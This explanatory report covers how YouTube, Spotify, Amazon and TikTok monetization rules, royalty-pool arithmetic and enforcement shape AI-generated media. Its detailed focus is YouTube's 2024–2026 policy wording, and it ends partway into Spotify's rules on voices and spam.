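# How platform payment rules govern AI-generated media

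## How platforms pay producers, and why payment rules act like law

Synthetic media is video, audio, images or text that a generative AI model has made or substantially altered. Much of it reaches the public through a few commercial platforms: YouTube for video, Spotify and its rivals for music, Amazon for self-published books, and Meta, TikTok and X for short clips and posts. These companies host the work and pay for some of it. Earning money this way is called monetization. Demonetization usually means that a platform withdraws the income but may leave the content online. Each company sets its conditions for payment in contracts and help pages that it writes itself and can revise within months. These conditions may well matter more from day to day than any statute to someone who makes AI videos or songs for a living.

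*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the public policies of 40 large social media platforms, collected in the spring of 2025. Twenty-seven had explicit rules on AI-generated content. Eighteen addressed disclosure or labels, and only six limited what such content could earn. Six probably understates the reach of payment rules, because the sample leaves out Spotify and Amazon's bookstore, and because a general rule against paying for mass-produced or copied material can cover AI work without mentioning AI.

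### Four ways of paying

The simplest model is a share of advertising revenue. YouTube does this through the YouTube Partner Program, which channels must apply to join. It pays partners 55% of net revenue from the ads on an ordinary video's page, and 70% of net revenue from channel memberships and other payments by fans. The agreement doesn't guarantee any payment. Ad income depends on the ads shown with each video, so one channel's uploads reduce another's ad income only by competing for viewers.

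Spotify sets aside roughly two-thirds of its music revenue for royalties, about four-fifths of it for recordings and one-fifth for compositions. It divides the money by "streamshare", so a rights holder with 1% of a country's streams in a month gets 1% of the recording royalties there. The rights holder, often a record label or a distributor (a company that delivers music to many streaming services at once), pays the artist under a separate agreement. *From $11B in 2025 Payouts to What We're Building for Artists* (Hellman, 2026) puts Spotify's payments for 2025 at more than $11 billion and the number of new songs released each day at over 100,000.

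Spotify has no price per stream because it starts with a pool of money and then divides it. The often-quoted average of $0.003 to $0.005, which ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music* discusses, is total payments divided by total streams, so it changes whenever either number does.

Amazon also divides a pool of money, but by pages read. Authors who enroll an e-book in KDP Select make it available to subscribers of Amazon's reading service, long known as Kindle Unlimited and now Kindle+. According to Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+*, an author earns only the first time a subscriber reads or listens to a given page, and pages are measured in a standard unit so that font size and layout do not affect the count. Amazon reports that KDP Select authors earned a total of $67.0 million for June 2026. Amazon reviews and announces the size of the fund each month, and authors learn the rate for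 a page only after readers have read it. Spotify instead allocates a roughly stable share of its revenue.

The last model is the engagement bonus, such as TikTok's Creator Rewards. *Social Media Monetization*, a guide to these programs, describes the usual sequence. An account holder accepts the terms. The platform then reviews the applicant, calculates a payout based on performance, subtracts for restrictions and fees, and transfers the money once or twice a month. The platform defines what counts as performance and can change that definition.

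Under all four models, platforms pay for attention, measured in views, streams, pages read or engagement, regardless of production cost. This worked tolerably well when a song or book took real time to make, but a producer who can make one for pennies earns the same rate as everyone else.

### From a label to a terminated account

Platforms have several things they can do about content they dislike, and most of them stop short of deleting it.

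| Step | What the platform does | What the producer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Tells the audience that AI had a part in the work | Nothing directly; possibly some of the audience |
| Reach restriction | Keeps the work out of recommendations, playlists or search | Future audience, and the income that comes with it |
| Demonetization of one item | Limits or stops payment and leaves the work online | That item's income |
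| Withholding | Keeps back or reclaims earnings | Unpaid money from the past, sometimes deductions from future payments |
| Suspension from the payment program | Stops payment for a whole channel or account | All income from the platform's program |
| Removal | Takes the item down | That item's income and audience |
| Termination | Closes the account | The back catalog, the followers and all future income |

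The order reflects how severely each measure treats the content, which does not always match how much it hurts the producer. A professional with 500 videos would much rather lose one video than lose payment for all of them.

AI labels may not hurt producers. In earlier experiments that Gao and colleagues review, labels sometimes raised engagement and trust and sometimes lowered them. But a wrong label is hard to remove. Thirteen of the platforms in their sample apply labels automatically, and only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to appeal when a system had marked human work as AI-generated.

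Restricting reach costs producers more and is less visible. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, pointed out that public debate about moderation had focused on removal while platforms were making reduced visibility a common tool, using machine learning classifiers to identify the content. Medium, a platform for written articles, allows fully AI-generated articles to stay up but excludes them from algorithmic promotion. Gao and colleagues interpret the preference for downranking at Medium and the review site Yelp as a practical response to software that still cannot reliably identify AI text. A mistaken demotion seems less unjust than a mistaken deletion, but it is also harder for the writer to notice and therefore to contest.

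Platforms can reward producers with reach much as they do with money. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models creators who value both attention and money. It finds that a platform can profit from skewing its recommendations to reward creators even when it is free to pay them cash, and that under mild conditions it does best to pay cash only to the most able creators. If this is roughly right, most small producers work mainly for reach, and a platform can discipline them by reducing it, without changing any payments.

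YouTube is the most explicit about how it can restrict a producer's income. It can limit or stop ads on a video. It can withhold earnings connected with a violation or deduct them from the channel's unpaid balance or future earnings, and it can delay payment for up to 90 days while it investigates. It can also suspend a channel from the Partner Program or, in exceptional circumstances, terminate it. Reviewers cannot watch every video, so when they make a decision that can determine a whole channel's income, they may focus on its main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and those with the most watch time.

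### What exclusion does to a pool

Suppose a streaming service has $100 million to divide in a month and listeners play 10 billion streams. Each stream earns

$100,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = $0.01.

Now suppose that 1% of those streams are of AI-made tracks and the service excludes them from payment. The service then divides the same $100 million among 9.9 billion streams, so each earns about 1.01 cents. The producers of the excluded tracks lose $1 million between them. An artist with a million streams gets $10,101 instead of $10,000. Excluding a share s of streams multiplies everyone else's rate by 1 ÷ (1 − s), so excluding 10% would raise it by about 11%.

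The figures are illustrative, chosen for easy division. Real services calculate payments country by country, and Premium subscribers bring in more money than free users. The example also assumes that people keep playing the excluded tracks. If the service removed them and listeners played other songs instead, the rate would return to one cent and the other artists would collect the same $1 million through extra streams.

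Big labels can have reason to lobby for keeping some tracks out of the royalty pool, even though the losses from exclusion are concentrated and the gains are spread thinly. A big label holds a large share of all streams, so even a 1% gain is worth a substantial amount to it. Spotify cites dilution of the pool as a reason for its filter against spam uploads.

YouTube's pool for Shorts, its brief vertical videos, works differently. The money comes from ads that run between Shorts, and YouTube leaves the revenue from ineligible views out of the pool along with the views themselves. In an example from YouTube, one country has 100 million views and $100,000 of ad revenue in a month. A fifth of the Shorts use one music track, so $10,000 goes toward music licensing and $90,000 into the Creator Pool. A creator with a million views is allocated 1% of the pool, or $900, and keeps 45% of that, or $405.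 If 1% of views became ineligible and the mix of music stayed the same, the pool would shrink to $89,100 over 99 million views, and the creator would still get $405. Other creators therefore have no direct financial reason to want AI-made Shorts excluded, whereas musicians on a streaming service do have a reason to want AI-made music excluded. On Amazon, that incentive depends on whether the company keeps the fund the same size after it excludes something.

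Critics of streamshare have proposed a "user-centric" alternative. As ABC News describes it, each subscriber's money would go only to the artists that subscriber played. An AI track would then earn nothing from people who never listened to it, which would mostly resolve the question of dilution.

### When it pays to upload anyway

Exclusion only works if the platform finds the tracks. Take a producer who is deciding whether to upload one more AI-made song. Let d be the chance that the platform catches it before paying, v the number of streams it will get, r the rate per stream and c the cost of making and uploading it. Uploading pays while

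(1 − d) × v × r > c.

With 2,000 streams at $0.003 each, the track would gross $6. If it cost the producer $0.50, the platform would have to catch it with a probability above 1 − 0.50 ÷ 6, or about 92%, to make uploading it unprofitable on average. At a detection rate of 50%, the expected profit is $2.50 a track, or $2,500 for a thousand tracks.

The 2,000 streams and the 50-cent cost are invented, and the per-stream rate is the low end of the commonly quoted average. The required detection rate is sensitive to all three. If the cost falls to five cents, it rises above 99%. If expected streams fall to 200, the track grosses 60 cents and a detection rate of 17% is enough. The condition also assumes that the producer cares only about the average result and, when caught, loses only the payment for that track.

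The last assumption is the one a platform can most easily change. Suppose that being caught also costs a penalty F, in fees or in the future income of a closed account. The producer now gives up once

d > (v × r − c) ÷ (v × r + F).

With F at $50, the threshold drops from 92% to about 10%. This largely explains why YouTube suspends whole channels and forbids people with a demonetized channel from starting another to get around the restriction. If a producer can open a new account in ten minutes, F is close to zero and the threshold returns to about 92%. But heavy penalties are just as harsh for a human musician whom a detector has flagged by mistake.

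Restricting a track's reach also lowers its expected income. Cutting its streams by 92% has the same effect as catching 92% of such tracks. On Spotify, a cut of a little over half would eliminate the recording royalties in this example, because recordings with fewer than 1,000 streams in twelve months earn none.

A platform might also give up on detection and change what it pays for. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models a platform that cannot tell AI work from human work at all. Each creator either makes something by hand, at a cost and to their own taste, or takes a free random draw from an AI model, or makes nothing. An item of type y earns its creator

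V(y) = (1 − γ) × (p(y) ÷ q(y))^α,

where p is how much of the audience wants that type, q how much of it the platform already has, γ the platform's cut, and α a number between 0 and 1 that governs how quickly crowding reduces income. With α at one half, an item in a niche where demand is four times supply earns four times as much as an item in a genre where supply is four times demand. AI models overproduce some types, so without intervention those genres flood and the niches go short. Chaimanowong shows that the platform can raise its own profit by returning some revenue to a portion of its creators under a rule that depends only on what it can observe, and that this draws more people into making high-value work by hand.

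The result is attractive because it eliminates d, but it rests on some strong simplifications. In the model, each creator makes at most one item, which excludes producers with a thousand uploads, and people who use AI put no effort into shaping the output.

### How demonetization became a tool of control

YouTube had rules by 2015 about which videos were suitable for advertisers, but few people noticed them until August 2016, when it changed how it told creators that a video had lost its ads. A more serious change began in March 2017, when AT&T, Johnson & Johnson and other companies pulled their advertising after press reports that ads were running beside extremist and hateful videos. YouTube then tightened its rules, demonetized videos across the site and relied more on machine learning to decide which ones. Creators called this the "Adpocalypse". In August 2017, YouTube added colored dollar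 icons to creators' dashboards to show the status of each video. Early in 2018, it raised the entry requirements for the Partner Program and dropped channels with fewer than 1,000 subscribers, including some that had been earning money.

The boycott gave YouTube a reason to act on a very large number of videos and a way to do so without deleting them. Its current rules go beyond the content of videos and let it turn off monetization for seriously harmful behavior on or off the site. YouTube tells partners that everyone's earnings suffer when advertisers lose trust.

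Media researchers who studied this period describe the result as tiered governance, in which producers on the same platform get different rules, resources and protection when something goes wrong. In 2017 YouTube removed the ads from YouTuber Casey Neistat's video about the mass shooting in Las Vegas but kept them on talk show host Jimmy Kimmel's monologues about the same event. Neistat guessed that Kimmel's network, ABC, had a deal to sell its own ads. Creators with large audiences had a named contact at the company who could help with disputes, while small creators had an appeals form. Because most views come in the first day or two, an appeal could succeed after the ad revenue had already been lost. Many creators developed their own theories about what triggered the classifier, and people with opposing politics concluded that YouTube was punishing their views.

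The idea that platforms govern owes much to *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018), a study of how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube moderate speech that draws on interviews and internal documents. Klonick described platforms as having a central body, detailed rules, procedures for applying those rules before and after publication, and a habit of revising them under outside pressure. Klonick argued that the usual legal analogies (a broadcaster, a newspaper editor, a company town) fit this system badly. The study placed platforms between the state and the speaker, the two parties in the older picture of speech regulation. The essay *Free Speech Is a Triangle* presents a similar picture, with states, platforms and speakers at the corners. Klonick's main worries were unequal access and weak accountability. Platforms answer to users only indirectly, through the advertising that users' attention brings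 in.

That study examined what stays up. Later work examines who gets paid, where advertisers have a more direct say. Joseph and Bishop (2024), in *Advertising as governance*, use the YouTube Partner Program to argue that advertising is a key form of platform governance that scholars have neglected. *Monetization Governance* (2025), by the advocacy group What To Fix, uses the term in its title for the way platforms moderate "who and what gets paid". Evidence on how they do this is scarce. According to Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Content*, platforms' transparency centers barely mention monetization policies, let alone publish figures on enforcement. What To Fix's *Democracy at Risk* (2026) reports routine violations of these policies and asks the European Union for oversight. The group is campaigning for regulation, so its findings deserve some caution, but the complaint about missing data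 seems fair because outsiders cannot estimate d for any platform from what the platform publishes.

### Is a contract term governance?

A lawyer for a platform would answer most of this by saying that a payment condition is a term in a contract between private parties, and that nobody has to join the YouTube Partner Program. YouTube gives written notice of changes that might affect a partner, and a partner who dislikes them may stop using the feature or end the agreement. The lawyer would add that a magazine does not govern a columnist by ceasing to buy the columnist's work. TikTok's documents support this view with the line "You and TikTok are, and will remain at all times, independent contractors", from which Annabell, Bishop and Goanta (2025) take the title of their article on how the documents classify influencers.

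The objection is right about the legal form, and contract law sets some limits on what platforms can do with it. But contracts are a common tool of private governance. Klonick cites earlier legal scholarship on private actors who set, implement and enforce standards through agreements, tasks traditionally expected of government.

Platform payment rules also differ from a magazine's terms with its columnists. An editor deals with columnists one at a time, while YouTube offers standard terms to nearly everyone and changes them for all partners together. Producers can leave a platform, but it is difficult. Subscribers do not move with a channel, and an author in KDP Select has promised not to sell or distribute the e-book anywhere else during the enrollment period. Hellman puts Spotify at roughly 30% of all recorded music revenue, and few working musicians could give up their income from it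 over a clause they disliked. Where there is a royalty pool, a decision about one producer also changes the income of all the others, who have no part in that producer's contract. Tax rules can affect other people's income in this way, but a magazine's terms with one columnist generally don't.

So "governance" seems a fair description, with two qualifications. The term describes what the rules do, without settling whether platforms have any right to do it. The rules also have power only over producers who are paid or want to be. Someone who posts AI-made video for political ends or for fun, and never applied for payment, has nothing to lose from demonetization, so a platform that objects to the video has to use the other steps.

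## YouTube: which AI-made videos lose advertising revenue

YouTube doesn't bar channels from its Partner Program simply for using generative AI. Matt Halprin, its head of trust and safety, called the company "agnostic" about creators' tools in an interview summarized in Engadget's *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*. ("Slop" is low-quality AI content made in bulk to collect views.) YouTube does withhold ad revenue from channels whose videos are too much alike and from channels that depend on shock or distress. Since July 2026, it has also explicitly denied ad revenue to videos in which an AI-generated person gives information on subjects such as health or money. YouTube is stricter about music. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, reports that it is excluding fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts.

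### From "repetitious" to "inauthentic"

YouTube's rule against mass-produced videos predates the current surge in AI video. In July 2024 the rule did not mention AI. It barred "repetitious content", defined as content so similar that viewers may have trouble telling one video from another. Typical signs were a template with little or no variation and a format that anyone could easily repeat at scale. Examples included slideshows with hardly any narration and "mindless content" of low educational value. A channel with "many" such videos could lose all its monetization.

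On July 15, 2025, YouTube renamed the category "inauthentic content". Many creators thought the change targeted AI, which YouTube denied. PPC Land quotes a YouTube community manager who called the change "a minor update" and gave two examples of mass production: narrated stories that differ only superficially, and slideshows that share the same narration. AI makes both much cheaper to produce, but neither requires it. Rene Ritchie, YouTube's liaison to creators, wrote that the company welcomes people who use AI tools to improve their storytelling, according to Social Media Today.

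The version of this rule in place in January 2026 still did not mention AI. It dropped the word "many" from the 2024 version, so a channel with a mixed back catalog could now lose its monetization for having "videos that violate our guidelines".

By June 2026 YouTube had revised the wording again without changing the policy's name or the dated notice at the top of the page. In January the substance of each video had to be "relatively varied", and by June it had to be "materially varied". The January version ruled out content that a creator had produced from a template and repeated at scale, while the June version ruled out content that "appears" to come from a template and "can be" repeated. This moved the test from how a creator made a video, which reviewers can rarely see, to how the video looks. It also removed a possible defense for people who make similar-looking videos slowly and by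 hand.

The June page also included the rule's first example about AI, which was content that used generic templates, seemed mass-produced, and lacked the creator's own insights or perspective.

### The July 2026 text

A month later YouTube split the rule into three categories. The table shows what changed between the June and August 2026 help pages.

| Point | June 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
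| Name | Inauthentic content | Generic or repetitive content, with two further categories beside it |
| Test of similarity | Can the average viewer clearly tell the videos apart? | Might the videos feel repetitive to someone who watches several in a row? |
| Is variety enough? | Yes, a channel whose videos clearly differ may earn | No, each video must also have creative, educational or other value |
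| Recurring characters | No mention | Fine if each episode has its own story; ineligible if the same situation keeps ending the same way |
| AI templates | Ineligible if generic | Ineligible if generic or unoriginal |
| Shock and distress | No mention | Ineligible as "unsatisfying or off-putting content" |
| AI personas | No mention | Ineligible on sensitive topics |

YouTube also moved two old examples, reading other people's text aloud and changing a song's pitch or speed, into its separate rule on reused content. That rule covers channels that repurpose existing material without adding much to it.

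"Unsatisfying or off-putting content" covers videos that rely on emotionally manipulative formulas, imitate existing formats until they feel interchangeable, or shock people only to get views. Examples on YouTube's August page include unrelated AI clips stitched together for surprise, and realistic images that trick viewers into believing that a celebrity has died or a natural disaster has occurred. According to The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026), Halprin said that channels built on such material can lose monetization whether or not they use AI.

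The persona rule, by contrast, depends on AI. It applies to channels that use AI-generated personas "to deliver information on sensitive topics", including any content presented as advice from a human expert on health, legal issues, finances or politics. YouTube's examples are an AI "doctor" who offers diagnoses or remedies, AI podcast hosts who give investment tips, and AI personas who interpret laws. Channels can still earn money from AI personas in other contexts.

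The wording leaves some cases open. Read literally, the opening sentence excludes both a cartoon robot that explains tax law, a sensitive topic, and a licensed physician who speaks through an AI avatar. The robot does not pretend to be human, however, and the physician is a real expert. YouTube's stated purpose is to protect viewers who may be confused, which gives it less reason to exclude the robot.

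News is another hard case for the persona rule. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels that used synthetic hosts and automated narration to imitate war reporting, and sometimes reported events that never happened. The hosts gave information about politics, which the rule covers, but a news anchor does not exactly give advice. YouTube would not need the persona rule to act against this network, because the channels posted duplicated and near-identical videos, and invented events presented as news would probably count as misleading narratives.

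### Did the rules change?

A YouTube spokesperson said that the company had updated "public-facing guidance" to give creators more useful feedback and that "our rules around content monetization have not changed", according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026). Halprin was more emphatic, saying "there's no change in our underlying policy at all", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*.

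The statement is mostly reasonable for generic content, since slideshows and templated stories were ineligible both before and after the change. But YouTube removed the assurance that a channel may earn if the average viewer can clearly tell its videos apart. In June, a channel with varied but worthless videos could have relied on that assurance.

The off-putting category has a partial precedent in YouTube's guidelines on which individual videos suit advertisers. In March 2026, YouTube announced that videos showing young-looking people or animals in distress, with gore or body parts included for shock, could not earn ad revenue. That rule is much narrower than one against manipulative formulas.

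The persona rule is the hardest to reconcile with YouTube's statement. The closest thing on the June page is a clause on "creator integrity", under which YouTube expects partners to be who they say they are and to avoid deceptive practices. A fake physician could plausibly breach it, although YouTube's examples are inflated view counts and financial abuse. It is hard to see how the clause would apply to a channel that openly says its doctor is an AI character. The published text of the rule therefore changed, because the August page excludes such a channel even if it publishes accurate advice on a different subject every week, and nothing in the June rule on inauthentic content excluded it.

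YouTube may still be describing its practice correctly. Its reviewers could have been working from fuller internal instructions that already excluded videos with AI doctors from advertising revenue. Outsiders cannot check whether such instructions existed, but if they did, creators were subject to a rule they could not read.

When YouTube calls a revision a clarification rather than a change, it has less reason to send partners the written notice it promises for changes. In August, the newest notice at the top of the policy page was still the one from July 2025. Creators also cannot easily argue that their older videos predate a clarified rule, because the rule has supposedly always applied.

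### How YouTube judges a channel

YouTube's *Monetization systems or 'the ads algorithm' explained* describes automated systems that assess individual videos and whole channels. Human reviewers also check channels regularly. They may look at a channel's main theme, the videos with the most views and watch time, titles, thumbnails, descriptions and the "About" section.

This sample is not random, which can change the outcome of a review. If 20 of a channel's 200 videos are templated clips, ten videos picked at random would miss all 20 about a third of the time. But if those clips are also the channel's most popular videos, a reviewer who starts with the most viewed will see little else. This method makes sense if the aim is to judge the videos that earn the most, since ad revenue follows views, but it is harsh on a creator whose only low-effort video happened to go viral.

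It is unclear how many rule-breaking videos a channel can have before it loses monetization. The Desk reports that "excessive amounts" of content from any of the categories can get a channel removed from the program. The persona rule has no such threshold and makes channels that upload the content ineligible. For reused content, YouTube puts the burden of proof on the creator, since a channel can lose monetization if reviewers cannot clearly tell who made the videos.

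YouTube may suspend a channel, withhold the earnings connected with a violation, and refund advertisers. Since July 2024, some channels have had seven days to appeal before a suspension takes effect, and those whose appeals fail can reapply after 90 days. Creators who repeatedly fail to disclose AI use also risk suspension under YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*.

The videos can stay on YouTube if they follow its Community Guidelines, which apply to all uploads. Engadget wrote that YouTube would remove the three types of content from the site, but the same article explained that the payment rules affect only people who want to earn money.

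### Three invented channels

Suppose a channel stars "Dr. Mira", a photorealistic AI woman in a white coat who explains how to sleep better and lower blood pressure. The August page's description of excluded personas fits her almost exactly. She is excluded even if her advice is accurate. The wording has no exception for disclosure, so telling viewers that she is AI would not seem to help. If the owner dropped the doctor and personally narrated the same scripts over AI-made diagrams, the persona rule would no longer apply.

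An animated series about two sisters who run a lighthouse should keep its advertising revenue, even if its creator writes the scripts and generates every image and voice with AI. YouTube expressly allows creators to use AI to visualize a character and story they invented, and it allows series that follow the same characters through distinct storylines. The series could lose its revenue if storm episodes drew the most views and the creator made 40 of them, each ending when the sisters save a sinking boat. The characters would then repeatedly face the same situation with the same outcome, and reviewers who looked at the newest and most viewed videos would see mostly these episodes.

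The last channel publishes AI-made clips in which a stranger rescues a kitten from a flood, a railroad track or a burning shed. The clips all follow one template, and YouTube lists repeated scenarios of animals in exaggerated peril as an example of off-putting content. That category also covers staged rescues, so filming real kittens would not make the clips eligible for advertising revenue. The June text would probably have excluded this channel too, as templated content. Only Dr. Mira's result clearly depends on the July revision.

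### Videos for children

If the lighthouse series were for children, YouTube would apply further conditions to it. Its "quality principles" for content made for kids list six faults:

- heavy promotion of products
- encouragement of bad behavior
- false claims to be educational
- stories that are hard to follow
- sensational or misleading material
- strange use of characters that children know, such as putting them in risky situations

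YouTube can limit or remove ad revenue for a single video with one of these faults without penalizing the whole channel. A channel that focuses heavily on low-quality children's videos can lose its place in the Partner Program.

These principles addressed automation before the general rules did. In 2024, YouTube warned that incomprehensible children's videos often result from mass production or automatic generation. The item on strange use of characters came later. Because the principles concern what a child sees, most of them apply to AI-made videos without special wording. For example, a video that promises to teach counting but shows seven apples under the number eight is deceptively educational, whether or not it was made with AI.

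### How much AI video YouTube carries

YouTube receives more than 20 million uploads a day, according to Tubefilter. No outside study has measured what share of them is AI-made, but two counts from 2025 provide partial evidence.

Nine of the world's 100 fastest-growing YouTube channels in July 2025 showed only AI-generated videos, according to the Guardian's analysis of data from the analytics firm Playboard (Bharadia, 2025, *AI-created videos are flooding YouTube, experts say*). A ranking by growth favors novelties, so this count is a better guide to where new audiences were going than to AI's share of all viewing.

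The *AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, a video-editing software company, used data from October 2025. In the larger of its two exercises, researchers manually reviewed the top 100 trending channels in every country, identified the AI slop channels, and took their views, subscribers and estimated earnings from the statistics site Social Blade. *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports that, worldwide, Kapwing found 278 channels out of 15,000, just under 2%, that posted only AI-generated video. Together they had 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and estimated earnings of about $117 million a year.

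For the other exercise, Kapwing opened a new account and recorded the first 500 Shorts in its feed. It classified 104 (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", its term for compulsive and nonsensical video, whether or not it is AI-made. The first 16 Shorts were neither.

The 21% figure covers only what YouTube showed one viewer with no history in one session. A recommendation system chose the 500 Shorts, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 3.6 percentage points either way, does not apply. Regular viewers may see a much higher or lower share, and many of the 104 videos may have been eligible for payment under YouTube's rules.

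The earnings estimates are weaker still. Kapwing's top channel, India's Bandar Apna Dost, shows a realistic monkey in human situations. It had 2.07 billion views, and Kapwing estimated its earnings at $4.25 million a year. Kapwing used an average rate per thousand views and acknowledges that it does not know whether such channels are monetizing. In YouTube's worked example for Shorts, in the previous section, a creator received $405 for a million views. At that rate, 2.07 billion views would bring in about $840,000, roughly a fifth of Kapwing's estimate. Neither is the channel's actual rate, but the difference shows how much such estimates depend on the rate chosen.

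Even the lower figure would be a strong incentive. Michigan Public (2025) reported that an AI video maker named Garilao spends an hour or two on each video and made $9,000 in May, his best month. That was more than a year's salary in the kind of entry-level job he expected after graduating. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* cites the journalist Max Read, who says most slop producers come from middle-income countries where median wages are below what YouTube can pay. A modest risk of demonetization therefore won't deter many people in those countries.

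### From lost ads to closed channels

YouTube can demonetize a channel and later terminate it, as happened with some publishers of fake film trailers. Hutchinson cites a May 2025 report by the trade publication Deadline that YouTube had demonetized channels that published AI-generated movie trailers. The channels stayed online at first. YouTube later terminated two of them, which by then had more than 2 million subscribers and over a billion views between them, according to MilX, a company that sells services to creators. Channels that large may have reasons to continue without ad revenue, such as sponsorship or the hope of rejoining the program.

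In January 2026 Kapwing checked its list again and found that 16 large AI slop channels had disappeared or were empty. Together they had 35 million subscribers, 4.7 billion views and estimated earnings of $9.8 million a year. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) states that YouTube terminated all 16. But Net Influencer's *YouTube removes major AI slop channels* reports that 11 had disappeared and five still existed without any videos, which their owners could have removed themselves. A YouTube spokesperson confirmed that the company had terminated several channels for breaching its spam policies, according to IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?*. The 16 channels made up about 6% of the 278 AI-only channels in Kapwing's count and had 16% of their subscribers.

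*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, a 2026 paper by Google researchers Liu, Orten and colleagues, reports a much larger number. It describes a system that terminated 130,000 channels in six months on a "major Online Video Platform". The platform is most likely YouTube, but Google has not confirmed this, as Outlook Respawn's *Google AI spam system terminated 130K channels in six months* notes.

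The system works on groups of accounts because generative AI can make every clip slightly different, which defeats software that looks for copies. One component detects accounts that appear to be related, and another detects patterns typical of synthetic spam. Language models, fine-tuned by training a small number of added parameters, then interpret new trends in the spam. The 130,000 channels belonged to 50,000 clusters, an average of between two and three channels per cluster.

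Liu and colleagues also report that automation cut human review by half, saving about 83 hours. If that figure covers the same six months, the remaining 83 hours would average six seconds per terminated cluster, and most of the decisions would have been automatic in practice. In the abstract, they describe the system's understanding of spam trends as high-precision but give no rate of mistaken terminations.

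These enforcement figures all count channels that closed or emptied and leave out those that lost only their ad revenue, which is what the Partner Program rules are mainly about. The figures therefore can't show how often YouTube has used the persona rule, or whether the July 2026 text led to more demonetization.

### Creators who never appear on camera

The complaints began with the 2025 wording. Digiday's *YouTube's AI slop crackdown has creators concerned, marketers cheering* reported that some creators were wary of the change, while marketers considered it good for the platform. YouTube's communications lead, Nicole Bell, replied that the update was minor. By June 2026, the German news site News.de had reported in *YouTube greift durch* that more and more creators were losing ad revenue, including large and established channels.

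Constantin describes a complaint from "faceless" creators, who narrate over images or footage without appearing on screen. Such channels existed for years before generative AI, but their owners say YouTube's recommendations now favor on-camera hosts and penalize even faceless videos made without AI. YouTube has also tested a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale. Viewers' guesses are a doubtful way to identify AI-made videos, because a person's flat narration over stock footage can sound synthetic.

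Outsiders can't easily verify the complaint about recommendations, but the payment rules give faceless creators some reason to worry. YouTube's list of acceptable uses of existing material includes content that primarily features the uploading creator, and content in which the creator is visible or explains what they added. Hosts demonstrate authorship just by appearing on camera, while a faceless narrator has to demonstrate it some other way to a reviewer who may watch only a few videos and can demonetize the channel if authorship is unclear.

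YouTube has responded to the charge of vagueness with the July 2026 text, which it presents as more actionable feedback. Search Engine Journal agrees that the old "inauthentic" label gave creators little idea of what put their earnings at risk. The new names should help creators who have just lost monetization understand which fault the reviewer found. They are less useful beforehand, because people could easily disagree about whether a series "may feel repetitive" or is "unsatisfying", and the text gives no number for "excessive amounts".

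One argument for leaving the number out is that if YouTube allowed a channel up to 30% templated videos, some producers would aim for 29%. But a vague rule hurts a careful creator more than a spammer with 20 channels, who can treat each one as an experiment and learn from the ones that fail. Enforcing the rule against clusters of related channels would reduce the spammer's advantage, because one finding can close all 20. It also creates a risk for legitimate businesses that run several related channels, though, a concern that Outlook Respawn raises. A small company that publishes the same history series in five languages might look like a spam network to software that searches for related accounts and similar videos.

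## Spotify: equal royalties, restricted reach

Spotify mostly keeps paying for AI music but may stop recommending it, whereas YouTube often stops paying for a video but leaves it online. In September 2025 Spotify wrote that it bases royalties on listener engagement and that "all music is treated equally, regardless of the tools used to make it." A fully AI-generated song therefore earns as much per stream as one made by people, provided it gets enough genuine plays.

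Spotify has since added rules on voices, spam, credits and artists' identities. None sets a lower royalty rate for AI music, but several affect how many people hear it.

### The 1,000-stream threshold

One of the main obstacles to earning money from mass uploads is Spotify's minimum-stream rule, which doesn't mention AI. According to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*, since April 2024 a track has needed at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months to count toward recording royalties. It also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify keeps secret to make the rule harder to game. Spotify checks eligibility monthly, and a track that qualifies earns from all of that month's streams. Label Worx's *How Spotify Royalty Calculations Work Regarding Minimum Stream Eligibility* explains that streams from the months before it qualified stay unpaid. The rule covers only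 recordings, and RouteNote's *Spotify confirm changes to streaming royalties* points out that songwriters and publishers are still paid for tracks below the minimum.

Spotify's *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* explains that tens of millions of tracks were earning an average of $0.02 a month, while labels and distributors usually require $2 to $50 before anyone can withdraw money. These tracks had about 0.5% of streams, which Spotify calls "a material amount" of a pool that exceeded $10 billion in 2024. The figures fit only loosely, since 0.5% of $10 billion is $50 million, but even 100 million tracks at $0.02 a month would earn $24 million a year. Excluding 0.5% of streams adds about $50 to the royalties of an artist who earns $10,000.

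In a statement quoted by the distributor Symphonic, Spotify also said it expected the rule to stop uploaders from earning pennies on each of a huge number of tracks. The rule does this well when streams are spread thinly across tracks, but badly when a few tracks get most of them. For example, two producers might each upload 1,000 AI songs at a cost of 50 cents apiece and get 600,000 streams in a year at $0.003 per stream. If the first producer's songs get 600 streams each, they earn nothing, compared with $1,800 under the old rule, and the producer loses $500. If the second producer has ten songs with 40,200 streams each and 990 songs with 200 each, the ten hits still earn about $1,200, for a profit of about $700.

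The numbers are invented, but they show that the threshold penalizes thinly spread listening more than mass uploading itself. Someone who uploads a thousand songs can still make money if a few become hits, while a human hobbyist who gets 900 plays a year from loyal listeners can't.

### Voices, profiles and spam

Spotify announced an impersonation rule in September 2025 that allows a track to imitate a singer's voice only if that singer has authorized it. The rule covers AI voice clones and other vocal impersonation.

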